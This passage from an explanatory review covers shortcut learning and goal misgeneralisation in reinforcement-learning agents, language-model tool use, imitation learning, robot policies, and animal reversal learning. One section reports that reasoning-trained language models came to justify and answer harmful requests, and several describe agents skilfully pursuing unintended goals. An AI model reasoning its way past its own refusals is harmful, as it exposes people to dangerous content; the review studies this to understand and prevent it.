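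3. It simulates training by changing the feature values to increase p, with a bonus for uncertainty that keeps p from reaching 1.
4. If there is another training stage, it repeats the process with the new goal, starting from the values it has reached.

The change at each step of the simulation is

change in a feature's value = (1 − τ × v) × p × (1 − p) × learning rate

where τ (tau) sets the size of the bonus. The learning rate combines how quickly the network learns about that feature and how much training on the goal's other feature raises or lowers its value. Brown and Young estimated τ and these rates by fitting the model to the agents' choices.

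The first term works like the prediction error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which partly inspired the model. It is the same for both features of the goal and reaches zero when v = 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, so a goal's value stops rising at about 1.43. At that value, the agent pursues the goal 81% of the time.

To see how this produces the observed behaviour, suppose that every value starts at zero and training continues until the values settle. For a red cross, the fitted learning rates are about 4.1 for red and 8.5 for cross. Dividing 1.43 in that proportion gives red a value of 0.47 and cross 0.97. The same calculation for other training gives:

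| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so only 0.83 of the 1.43 is left to learn. Red's value rises by a third of that, and the cross's value reaches 0.36 instead of 0.97. The diamond keeps nearly all its value because the second stage contains no diamonds, so the agent never has to pass one by. In this simplified calculation, a red diamond is still worth 1.67, more than the red cross the agent was trained on last.

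Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a worthless second object in the maze. The model correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near ties. Its accuracy fell to 79.0% when they ignored the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the agents used to fit the model, but its error was hardly larger on agents they held back. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, its error on agents with two stages was about half that of a random guess.

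A version that considered only the last training stage was right 77.3% of the time, so the earlier stage matters. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous was right 87.1% of the time, so their order matters less, even though Brown and Young found strong effects of order when two goals shared a feature.

The model adds up feature values, so it can't represent a preference for particular combinations of colour and shape. The experiment is also a toy setting with one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one type of maze, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. The ranking of features is unlikely to carry over to other settings, since image networks trained on photographs often rely more on texture than on shape. The competition between an old feature and a new one is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the shared error.

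### Tags that trigger the wrong tool

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found a similar problem in an agent based on a language model, a network that reads and produces text. The agent could search the web or run Python code before answering a question. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 maths questions meant to need code, and rewarded it only for correct answers.

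In each training run, they added an irrelevant tag to all the factual questions. One tag looked like a label from a web index, another was the word "REFERENCE", and a third asked the agent to put its answer between two markers. They then gave the agent maths questions with and without the tag:

| Tag | Extra searches on harder maths | Extra searches on school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 19.9 points | 39.2 points |
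| Answer markers | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| "REFERENCE" | 7.7 points | 20.1 points |

The agent searched on 40.1% of the school maths questions with the web index label and 0.9% without it. Agents trained without tags showed an increase of less than two percentage points in every case.

A needless search doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, since the agent can ignore the result. With the web index label, accuracy on school maths was almost the same whether or not the tag was present. With the answer markers, it fell from 93.4% to 81.6% when the tag was present. Checking only final answers could therefore reveal the problem with the answer markers but miss it with the web index label.

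The effect depended on what share of the tagged training questions were factual. With the answer markers, searches on the harder maths rose by about 12 points when the share was 80%, but did not rise when it was 70%. This looks like a threshold, though each share was tested in only one training run.

The tag's meaning mattered too. When the researchers gave the factual questions tags that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, searches on maths questions rose by at most 3.5 points. The model had presumably learned from its earlier training on text to associate references with searching and notebooks with code. Rats have a somewhat similar bias towards linking tastes with illness, but theirs comes from evolution.

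### Penalising needless calls

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward for each unnecessary call. The tags then raised searches on maths questions by no more than 0.3 points. Accuracy on maths stayed about the same or improved.

During training the tag appeared only on factual questions, so the agent was never penalised for searching on a tagged maths question, and it isn't clear how the penalty worked. The agent may have learned to pay more attention to the question itself, or may have become reluctant to search. Yang and colleagues report the penalised agents' results only for maths, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The first would be more likely if the agents still searched just as often on factual questions and answered them just as accurately.

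### Does competence breed shortcuts?

Tags had no comparable effect on the other tool, running code. Agents trained with programming tags on the maths questions didn't run noticeably more code on tagged factual questions than agents trained without tags. During training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool that the agent has learned to use well, so more capable agents may be more vulnerable.

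They also switched the tags to check whether the programming tags were simply weaker. With search tags on the maths questions, agents still didn't run more code on factual questions. This supports their view that the kind of tag can't explain the whole difference.

But the comparison rests on one task that the agent learned and one that it didn't, and the tasks differ in more than how well the agent learned them. Before training, the model already answered more than half of the maths test questions correctly. If running code rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, the reward would have done little to increase how often the agent ran code, with or without a tag, so there would have been no growing habit for the agent to associate with the tag.

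The results therefore fit a narrower claim, that a tag becomes linked to a tool while the agent is learning to use that tool. Already being good at using the tool could hinder this link. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an agent that had mastered searching before the tag appeared would have little prediction error left to drive learning about the tag. Similarly, Brown and Young's agents learned less about crosses because they already valued red.

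A direct test would train one group of agents to search well before introducing the tag and another group with the tag from the start. The first group should be at least as vulnerable as the second if competence itself causes shortcuts, but less vulnerable if shortcuts form because the agent is still learning. Training on maths until the agent improves at using code would also show whether the programming tags then start to matter. Each comparison would need several runs, since Yang and colleagues trained a single 7-billion-parameter model once per condition, for only 30 steps.

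## When learned behaviour carries over to new situations

An agent rewarded only for reaching red crosses can't tell whether colour or shape matters. Likewise, a learner can't tell which of two rules is right if both fit everything it has experienced. Its biases determine which one it follows until new experience contradicts one of them.

*CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from a person's demonstrations, with the cup always next to a bowl. The robot can find the cup by looking at the cup, the bowl or both. Suppose the cup is always 10 cm to the right of the bowl, and the robot reaches for

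w × (cup's position) + (1 − w) × (bowl's position + 10 cm)

Any value of w works in training. If someone then moves the bowl 20 cm but not the cup, a robot with w = 1 still finds the cup, one with w = 0.5 misses by 10 cm, and one with w = 0 misses by 20 cm.

Sometimes the training doesn't even show what the designers wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about lines, and the training reward was the same either way. The choice came from the network's biases, such as the salience of each cue. (Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour in a similar test.)

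### What a rare exception costs

Training may include a few situations where the rules lead to different actions, but these can have little effect on what an agent learns. Suppose each level of a game has one coin, worth 1, which is at the far end in 98% of levels and somewhere else in 2%. An agent that always runs to the end earns at least 0.98 per level on average, so it loses at most 2% of the reward by following the wrong rule. If it also dies at obstacles in 6% of levels, halving those deaths would increase its reward more than learning to look for the coin.

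Let q be the chance that the agent goes to the coin when it isn't at the end. Leaving out deaths and coins touched by accident, the average reward is

0.98 + 0.02 × q

Training changes q through a score inside the network, with q = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The average push on that score is

0.02 × q × (1 − q)

At q = 0.01, this is about 0.0002, one-fiftieth of what it would be if every level had the coin away from the end. In 10,000 levels, the agent would meet about 200 displaced coins and reach about two of them. The push gets stronger as q rises towards one half, so long training can eventually correct the mistake.

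*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version for rewards between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that training can stop at any policy within some margin of the best, because it rarely finds the best one. If the share of training situations that separate the goals is no larger than that margin, training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. With a margin of 0.02, it can stop at the agent that always runs to the end, which then earns almost nothing in a game where the coin is never at the end. The proof shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on the learner's biases.

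### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. It differs from a loss of skill, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. During training, a second player visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced its partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner skilfully past the obstacles and kept incurring penalties.

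The reward had been correct throughout training, since the agent earned it only for the right order. The agent could see the penalties as they came in. Acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so in this case keeping its skill made the result worse.

Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two failures apart by comparing how well two explanations predict the agent's path. Either the agent was heading for some goal, or it was following a policy with no goal. In a small grid, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck after starting from a new place had a 7% probability. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments.

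Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task, for instance after a little more training. Their definition describes behaviour and doesn't require the network to contain anything like a desire.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent sees the screen, starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin.

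The number of coins collected can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent collected coins that were in its path and ran past the others.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made agents much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and larger shares helped more.

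Without those levels, the agent had learned two different wrong rules, one in its policy and one in its value estimate, which its training method, PPO, learns side by side. The value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, and it peaked just before the wall. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent whose policy matched its value estimate would have stopped there, but this one kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. An agent's value estimates are therefore not a reliable guide to what it will pursue.

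Sometimes the agent itself creates the new situation. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them, so collecting shields was usually right. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed instead of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced time without monsters and didn't make this mistake. Policy confounding also arises from the agent's own behaviour, but in that case the agent's routine hides information it will need later.

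### When more information makes driving worse

In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, without any reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets a view of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets a view of only the road. Both reproduce the recorded actions well, but the network with the dashboard view learns to brake when the light is on. When that network drives the car itself, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it can't use the light to decide when to start braking.

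The agent's own previous action can mislead it in the same way. If an expert changes action once every 20 steps, the rule "do what you did last time" matches the expert in 95% of the recorded steps. But an agent that follows this rule will never start braking, because it repeats its own previous action, not the expert's.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. But those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse than the other networks even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

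An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, shows the same pattern in simulated driving:

| | With the car's past path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-back recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Collision counts varied widely, but the other driving measures showed the same pattern. Testing on held-out recordings couldn't reveal the problem, because the expert was driving in those too.

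As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They look for the best subset by letting the network drive with different subsets, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the network's actions vary most between subsets. Either method provides experience that the recordings lack.

There are 2^n subsets of n inputs, so trying every subset is impractical for robots with cameras. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot whose image processing produces 153,600 numbers. When this robot used all its inputs, it succeeded only 2% of the time. The paper suggests that this was partly because the robot had too little training with the full set of inputs, so the extra information may not explain the whole failure.

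### Training where the agent has most to gain

In CoinRun, the researchers already knew which levels would fix the problem. More recent work tries to find such levels automatically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this using regret, the difference between the most reward an agent could have got in a level and the reward it did get.

In one maze, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and nearly 1 when it is elsewhere. If a second program (the adversary) chooses the levels with the highest regret, it will mostly choose levels where the cheese is not in the corner. A mouse that follows the wrong rule then loses almost all of its reward during training, instead of 2%.

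The aim is to find the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy whose largest regret is within 0.02 of that ideal therefore has a regret of at most 0.02 in each level, and also on average over any mixture of those levels. A policy trained the ordinary way to within the same margin could lose nearly everything when the mixture changes. The bound is looser if the agent sees only part of the level.

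An adversary that only looked for low rewards would be less useful, because it could choose levels where the mouse can't reach the cheese and there is nothing to learn. Regret in those levels is zero, because no policy could do better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ordinary training and several regret-based methods in three kinds of maze. In two of them, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels separated the intended goal from the wrong one. In the third, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The strongest method could also make small changes to levels, and used the true best reward to calculate regret. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

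The guarantee assumes that the adversary can find the levels with the highest regret, but in practice it sometimes can't. If no training level separates the goals and the adversary can't create one, it has no such level to select. Allowing edits that move the cheese away from the corner could solve this, even if the cheese was in the corner in every original level.

Regret is harder to estimate outside such simple mazes, because nobody usually knows the best possible reward. The more practical methods instead use the best result the agent has had in that level. If the mouse always goes to the corner and has never come across the cheese, its best and latest results are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0. Similarly, the animal that has stopped eating red berries never learns that some of them are safe.

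The problem was serious in a maze where the agent collects keys to open chests and gets a reward for each chest. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The levels that separated the goal of collecting keys from that of opening chests had 10 keys and only 3 chests, and the agent rarely got a high reward in them by chance. With estimated regret, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. The approach also needs the reward to be correct in rare situations, which designers are most likely to have overlooked.

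### Robots that go by the camera angle

Large collections of robot data can have the same weakness as a single game in which the coin never moves. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes from many separate projects. Each project used a narrow range of scenes and tasks, and images from different projects hardly overlap. In a simulator, the researchers told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different project.

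Xing and colleagues measure how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the camera's viewpoint, is linked to the task:

strength of link = 2 × I / (H(task) + H(viewpoint))

H is entropy, which measures in bits how varied something is. Two equally common viewpoints have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. I is the number of bits that the viewpoint reveals about the task. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For some simple collections, with equal numbers of recordings from two projects in the first three rows, it gives:

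| Recordings | I | Strength of link |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 from viewpoint A, task 2 from viewpoint B | 1 bit | 1 |
| Four tasks and four viewpoints in each project, none shared | 1 bit | 0.33 |
| As in the first row, but half of each project's recordings show task 3 | 0.5 bits | 0.40 |
| Ten tasks, each from its own viewpoint | 3.3 bits | 1 |

More variety within each project weakens the link by this measure. But in the second row, the viewpoint still shows which project a recording came from, which rules out half the tasks. The viewpoint reveals less when both projects share a task.

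Xing and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm with π₀ (pi-zero), a model already trained on a lot of robot data. They trained it further on one object seen from one camera and another object seen from a second camera. When they asked for either object using the other object's camera, the model succeeded only 20% of the time and often reached for the object it had been trained on with that camera. Adding recordings of a third object from both cameras raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera's viewpoint raised success to 55%.

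More variety can also make transfer worse. In a simulated test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but used different ones for each task. The viewpoint then revealed the task completely, as in the last row of the table, and success with new combinations fell to zero. Transfer depends on whether the irrelevant factor varies independently of the task.

The physical tests were small, and they don't show which shortcuts a policy trained on the full collection uses. But they suggest that a few well-chosen recordings can help more than many new ones with the same gaps.

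### Language models and changed rules

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and often also with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared how well behaviour learned by each method carries over when the rules of a task change.

In their card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave directions as compass points during training and as left or right in the test. The instructions always stated the current rule. Both methods started from the same model and used equal computation:

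| Task under the new rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The figures are the share of card games won and the share of correct steps in navigation. Supervised training greatly lowered scores, while the gains from reinforcement learning were mostly modest. Some of those gains depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback. In the text card game, the gain was about 6 percentage points with ten checks per problem, but half a point with one.

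Reinforcement learning failed when Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the original model, which didn't follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. They therefore gave the model some supervised training first, but if they gave it too much, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance under the new rule.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of the failure of supervised training to instructions that never changed during training, so a model could do well by ignoring the stated rule. When they varied the instructions, supervised models coped with new ones. Adding written-out reasoning to the answers also helped with harder problems, and combining the two matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests.

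But the rule was just as fixed for the models that Chu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. These models learned from their own answers, so the training may have done less to weaken their existing tendency to read the instructions.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained models on maths and tested them on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Supervised training carried over better when the answers came from a version of the same model that had been through reinforcement learning than when they came from a larger, stronger model.

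They also point out that earlier comparisons gave reinforcement learning more data, with eight generated attempts at each problem, while supervised training usually had one worked answer. In their own tests, reinforcement learning raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training with one answer per problem did worse, but it came close when given about 39,000 correct answers, the same number that reinforcement learning had produced. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts made it match reinforcement learning, perhaps because many of their steps were still sound. Supervised training on a mixture with 10% of the answers from the larger model did better than reinforcement learning.

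Larger sets of answers also included more of the rare problem-solving methods, which Hou and colleagues think explains much of the improvement. However, 90% of the best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The result shows that supervised training can pass on behaviour that transfers well, but not that it could have produced that behaviour by itself.

Training time also affects how well learned behaviour transfers. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths answers with long written-out reasoning. Performance on other tasks often fell at first, then rose above its starting level, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that nothing transferred. One model's score on a hard science test rose from 44.1% to 63.3% after eight passes through the data. With the same number of training steps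 but only one pass, it reached 46.8%.

Even learning to reason about a simple arithmetic game raised this model's science score to 53.0%. The model learned no science from the game, so it probably carried over a way of working, such as checking steps and going back after a mistake. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy only the length of the answers.

Supervised training can also hurt transfer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models on one task about predicting their own behaviour and tested them on others. Models scored below the untrained model after all three training recipes that included supervised training, and above it after all three that used only reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training didn't fully reverse the drop. More varied supervised data helped on a related task, but the model still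 did worse than a simple baseline.

The paper explains that the models had become stuck in one answer format and couldn't produce the formats other tests required. Something similar may have affected Hou and colleagues' results. After training on one answer per problem from the larger model, their model scored 1.1% on a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Guessing would have scored higher, so the model may often have failed to give its answer in a format that could be scored. A low score on a new task can therefore reflect a narrow habit of formatting answers as well as poor reasoning.

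In these studies, much of the difference in transfer between reinforcement learning and supervised training comes from how varied the data are, how much there is and how long training lasts. Reinforcement learning has an advantage when the worked answers are few and uniform, because it makes the model produce varied answers of its own. The studies don't support a general rule that reinforcement learning transfers and supervised training memorises.

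### Transfer that nobody wanted

Behaviour can also carry over too widely. Ren and colleagues found that their models became more willing to comply with harmful requests as they got better at reasoning. In its reasoning about such a request, a model would produce a justification, for example that the answer was for educational purposes, and then give harmful content.

The training data contained only maths, so the models hadn't become less safe by learning from harmful examples. Ren and colleagues compared training on the full answers with training on the same answers without the long reasoning. Training with the reasoning reduced safety much more, which suggests that the models had learned a general way of working through obstacles and applied it to their own reasons for refusing.

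The rules "keep looking for a way to answer" and "keep looking for a way to answer if the request is acceptable" lead to the same answers on maths problems, because answering a maths problem is always acceptable. Training on more maths problems, however varied, wouldn't teach the model which rule to follow. Adding requests that the model should refuse, with reasoning that ends in a refusal, would give it examples where the two rules lead to different answers.

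## Whether speed must cost flexibility

Most of these shortcuts speed up learning in familiar conditions but cause mistakes when conditions change. If this trade-off were unavoidable, the fastest learners would be the slowest to adjust. Some biologists expect this pattern in animals. *Factors Influencing Individual Variation in Farm Animal Cognition* describes the idea that bold, exploratory animals learn quickly in new situations but are relatively inflexible when the rules change, while cautious animals learn more slowly but adjust more easily.

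*A behavioural syndrome, but less evidence for a relationship with cognitive traits* reports that bolder, more active harvest mice learned a spatial task faster, and suggests that slower mice might be better at changing what they had learned. Such flexibility could explain why slow learners survive.

### Bees, flies and birds

Reversals offer a direct test of the idea. Raine and Chittka (2012), in *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees*, gave 18 bees from one colony a choice of yellow and blue artificial flowers. The yellow ones held sugar water twice as concentrated as the blue ones. After each bee had made at least 100 choices, and a night had passed, the researchers swapped the colours. They then fitted a curve to each bee's errors in each stage:

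errors = final level + A × e^(−x/t)

Here x is the number of choices since the bee first drank from the better colour, and A is how far its errors had to fall. A small t means fast learning. Bees that learned yellow quickly also tended to learn blue quickly, with a rank correlation of 0.60 (1 would mean the bees ranked in the same order both times).

A second experiment compared six colonies, using flowers that were either full or empty. Of 90 bees, 80 completed both stages. The correlation between the colonies' average speeds in the two stages was 0.87. Bees from the slowest colony took 105 choices to make 80% of their improvement in the first stage, compared with 29 for the fastest. The same colony was slowest in the reversal, at 33 choices, while the fastest took five.

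However, the count of choices starts only when a bee first drinks from the newly rewarded colour. In the second experiment, bees from three colonies made about 15 choices before doing so, while those from the other three made between 37 and 47. Six bees never tried the new colour and were left out of the comparison. Sticking with an old choice is a form of inflexibility that this measure excludes, so the correlations can't show whether quick learners also gave up the old colour sooner.

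Fruit flies show a similar but weaker pattern. In *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition*, Foley, Marjoram and Nuzhdin (2017) let flies from six genetic lines choose between foods that smelled of pineapple and grapefruit, one of which contained bitter caffeine. The flies took an average of 15 minutes to get halfway to their final preference. After the researchers swapped the foods, this took 10.7 minutes. Lines that learned faster at first also tended to reverse faster (correlation 0.64), but with only six lines, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

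In 19 wild-caught great-tailed grackles, a bird of the Americas, the number of trials needed to learn a first colour was also linked to the number needed to reverse it (Lukas, McCune and colleagues, *Bayesian reinforcement learning models reveal how great-tailed grackles improve their behavioral flexibility*). The birds needed about 28 more trials for the reversal than for the first colour.

The wider evidence on personality is mixed. In *Linking personality and cognition*, Dougherty and Guillette (2018) combined studies of traits such as boldness and exploration with measures of learning and reversal. They found a small link between personality and learning when they ignored its direction, but the direction varied so much that the average effect was close to zero. Fast explorers didn't generally learn faster or do worse at reversals than slow explorers. *The relationship between learning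 speed and personality is age- and task-dependent* reports that the link can change even within one species, the red junglefowl.

### What a correlation can hide

These comparisons count against a rule that fast learners are always inflexible. But they can't show that a shortcut costs a learner nothing, because individuals also differ in general ability. Suppose a shortcut cuts the trials a bee needs to learn a colour by a quarter, but adds a quarter to the trials it needs for a reversal. With invented numbers:

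| Bee | Trials to learn | Trials to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Able, without the shortcut | 20 | 20 |
| Able, with the shortcut | 15 | 25 |
| Less able, without the shortcut | 40 | 40 |
| Less able, with the shortcut | 30 | 50 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.72, even though the shortcut makes each bee slower to reverse, because the difference in ability is large enough to hide that effect. Raine and Chittka suggest that their colonies may differ in general learning ability.

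Research on quick decisions has a similar problem. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, people's accuracy depended both on how much evidence they required before answering and on how fast they gathered it. Someone who gathers evidence quickly can be faster and more accurate than someone who gathers it slowly, yet still make more mistakes when hurrying than when taking their time. Researchers can detect this loss of accuracy by changing how much the same person hurries. Heitz (2014) reviews this method in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*.

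A comparable test of learning would vary the strength of one shortcut in the same learner and change nothing else. The learner would learn a new link and then adjust to a change, once with the shortcut strong and once with it weak. Each round would use new cues, and half the learners would start with the strong version, so that practice doesn't distort the comparison. If the shortcut has lasting effects, researchers could instead randomly assign genetically identical animals to the two versions. Artificial agents make this easier because researchers can copy them exactly.

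A test of flexibility also has to use a change that the shortcut handles badly. A rat that attends only to colour loses nothing when food moves from red to blue, but it is at a disadvantage when food starts to depend on shape. Even a well-designed test could find that a learner becomes both faster and more flexible, if the learner wasn't making good use of its evidence to begin with.

### Practice that improves both

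In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that got better at learning with practice. He gave eight monkeys 344 problems. In each problem, a monkey chose repeatedly between two objects, and the food was always under the same one. The next problem used a new pair. On the first trial with each pair, the monkey could only guess. In the early problems, the monkeys did little better than chance on the second trial too, but by the end they were right on about 97% of second trials.

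Harlow called this a learning set. He then gave the monkeys problems in which the food moved to the other object partway through, and they learned to switch after a single mistake. One simple rule works in both cases: choose the same object after finding food, and the other one after finding nothing.

This rule relies on food always being under the better object. Suppose the better object has food under it 80% of the time and the other one 20% of the time. A monkey following the rule leaves the better object after each unlucky trial, so it chooses that object only 80% of the time, however long it practises. A learner that averages over many trials would eventually choose it almost every time, but would take longer to notice a reversal. The monkeys' experience therefore made them both faster and more flexible in problems with reliable rewards, but the rule they learned would do worse with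 unreliable ones.

The grackles' training shows how such a change might come about. Eight of the birds went through repeated reversals between a light grey and a dark grey tube. The average number of trials per reversal fell from 75 to 40. Lukas and colleagues explain the improvement with two numbers for each bird:

new association = (1 − φ) × old association + φ × reward

chance of choosing a tube is proportional to e^(λ × association)

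φ (phi) is how quickly the bird updates an association, and λ (lambda) is how strongly it favours the tube with the stronger association. During training, the average φ rose from 0.03 to 0.07 and the average λ fell from 4.2 to 3.2.

Suppose a reversal starts with an association of 0.7 for the old tube and 0.1 for the newly rewarded one, as in the researchers' calculations. The bird then has a 7% chance of trying the new tube if λ = 4.2 and a 13% chance if λ = 3.2. The association with the old tube halves after about 23 unrewarded choices if φ = 0.03 and after about 10 if φ = 0.07.

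Both changes have drawbacks in other conditions. A lower λ makes the bird choose the worse tube more often once it has learned which is better, unless faster updating offsets this by widening the gap between the associations. Faster updating also makes the bird overreact to bad luck when rewards are unreliable.

The size of the improvement is a little uncertain. Each bird's training ended when it had completed two reversals in a row within 50 trials, so some birds may have stopped after a lucky run. But the trained birds also did better than untrained ones on a puzzle box with several ways in, and were faster to try another way when the researchers closed one. It isn't clear which change in learning was responsible. Birds with either a high or a low λ opened the box in more ways than those in between, and only 12 to 15 birds took part in these comparisons.

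Practice on a single problem can sometimes increase flexibility too. In 1953 L. S. Reid reported that rats reversed a learned choice between black and white faster if they had kept practising it long after learning it than if they had stopped earlier. This overtraining effect is surprising because, under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, practice strengthens the old association, which should slow the reversal.

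Stuart Sutherland and Nicholas Mackintosh suggested that extra practice mainly strengthens attention to brightness. When the food moves from black to white, an overtrained rat keeps attending to brightness and soon tries white. A less practised rat may go back to testing irrelevant cues, such as left and right.

Many later experiments failed to find the effect. It appeared mostly with large rewards and fairly difficult visual choices, and rarely when rats had to choose between left and right. If the attention explanation is correct, extra practice would even hinder a rat when a different kind of cue becomes relevant, as with the mice that had to switch from digging material to odour.

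Raine and Chittka mention overtraining as a possible reason their bees learned the reversal faster than the original colour. But bumblebees naturally prefer blue, the correct colour in the reversal, so the reversal may have been easier to learn.

### Agents that learn how to learn

Artificial agents can acquire something like a learning set. In 2016 Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on many related problems. The network received its last action and reward as inputs. Suppose each problem has two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarding lever varies from problem to problem. Always pulling the left lever earns a reward only half the time, so training favours connections that make the next choice depend on the last result.

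The network learns in two ways, at different speeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly changes its connections over thousands of problems. The connections can then stay fixed while the network solves a new problem using only its memory of what has just happened. In 2018 Wang and colleagues trained such a network on a version of Harlow's task, and it learned to choose correctly from the second trial onward.

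But training of this kind doesn't always produce an agent that learns. In *Learning Not to Learn* (2020), Robert Lange and Henning Sprekeler examined when it produces a fixed rule instead. In their main example, an agent chooses repeatedly between a safe option, which always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one. The risky option's average reward differs from one lifetime to the next, with a mean of −1 across lifetimes. Within each lifetime, individual rewards vary around that lifetime's average.

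Suppose an agent tries the risky option n times and then commits to whichever option looks better. If it has T choices in total, it can expect to earn

−n + (T − n) × average gain per later choice

The first term is the cost of exploring. The gain grows with n, because more tries give a better estimate, but fewer choices are left in which to benefit. With invented settings, the best number of tries is:

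| Choices in a lifetime | Spread of averages between lifetimes | Spread of payments within a lifetime | Best number of tries | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 27 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 20 | About 90 | 81 |

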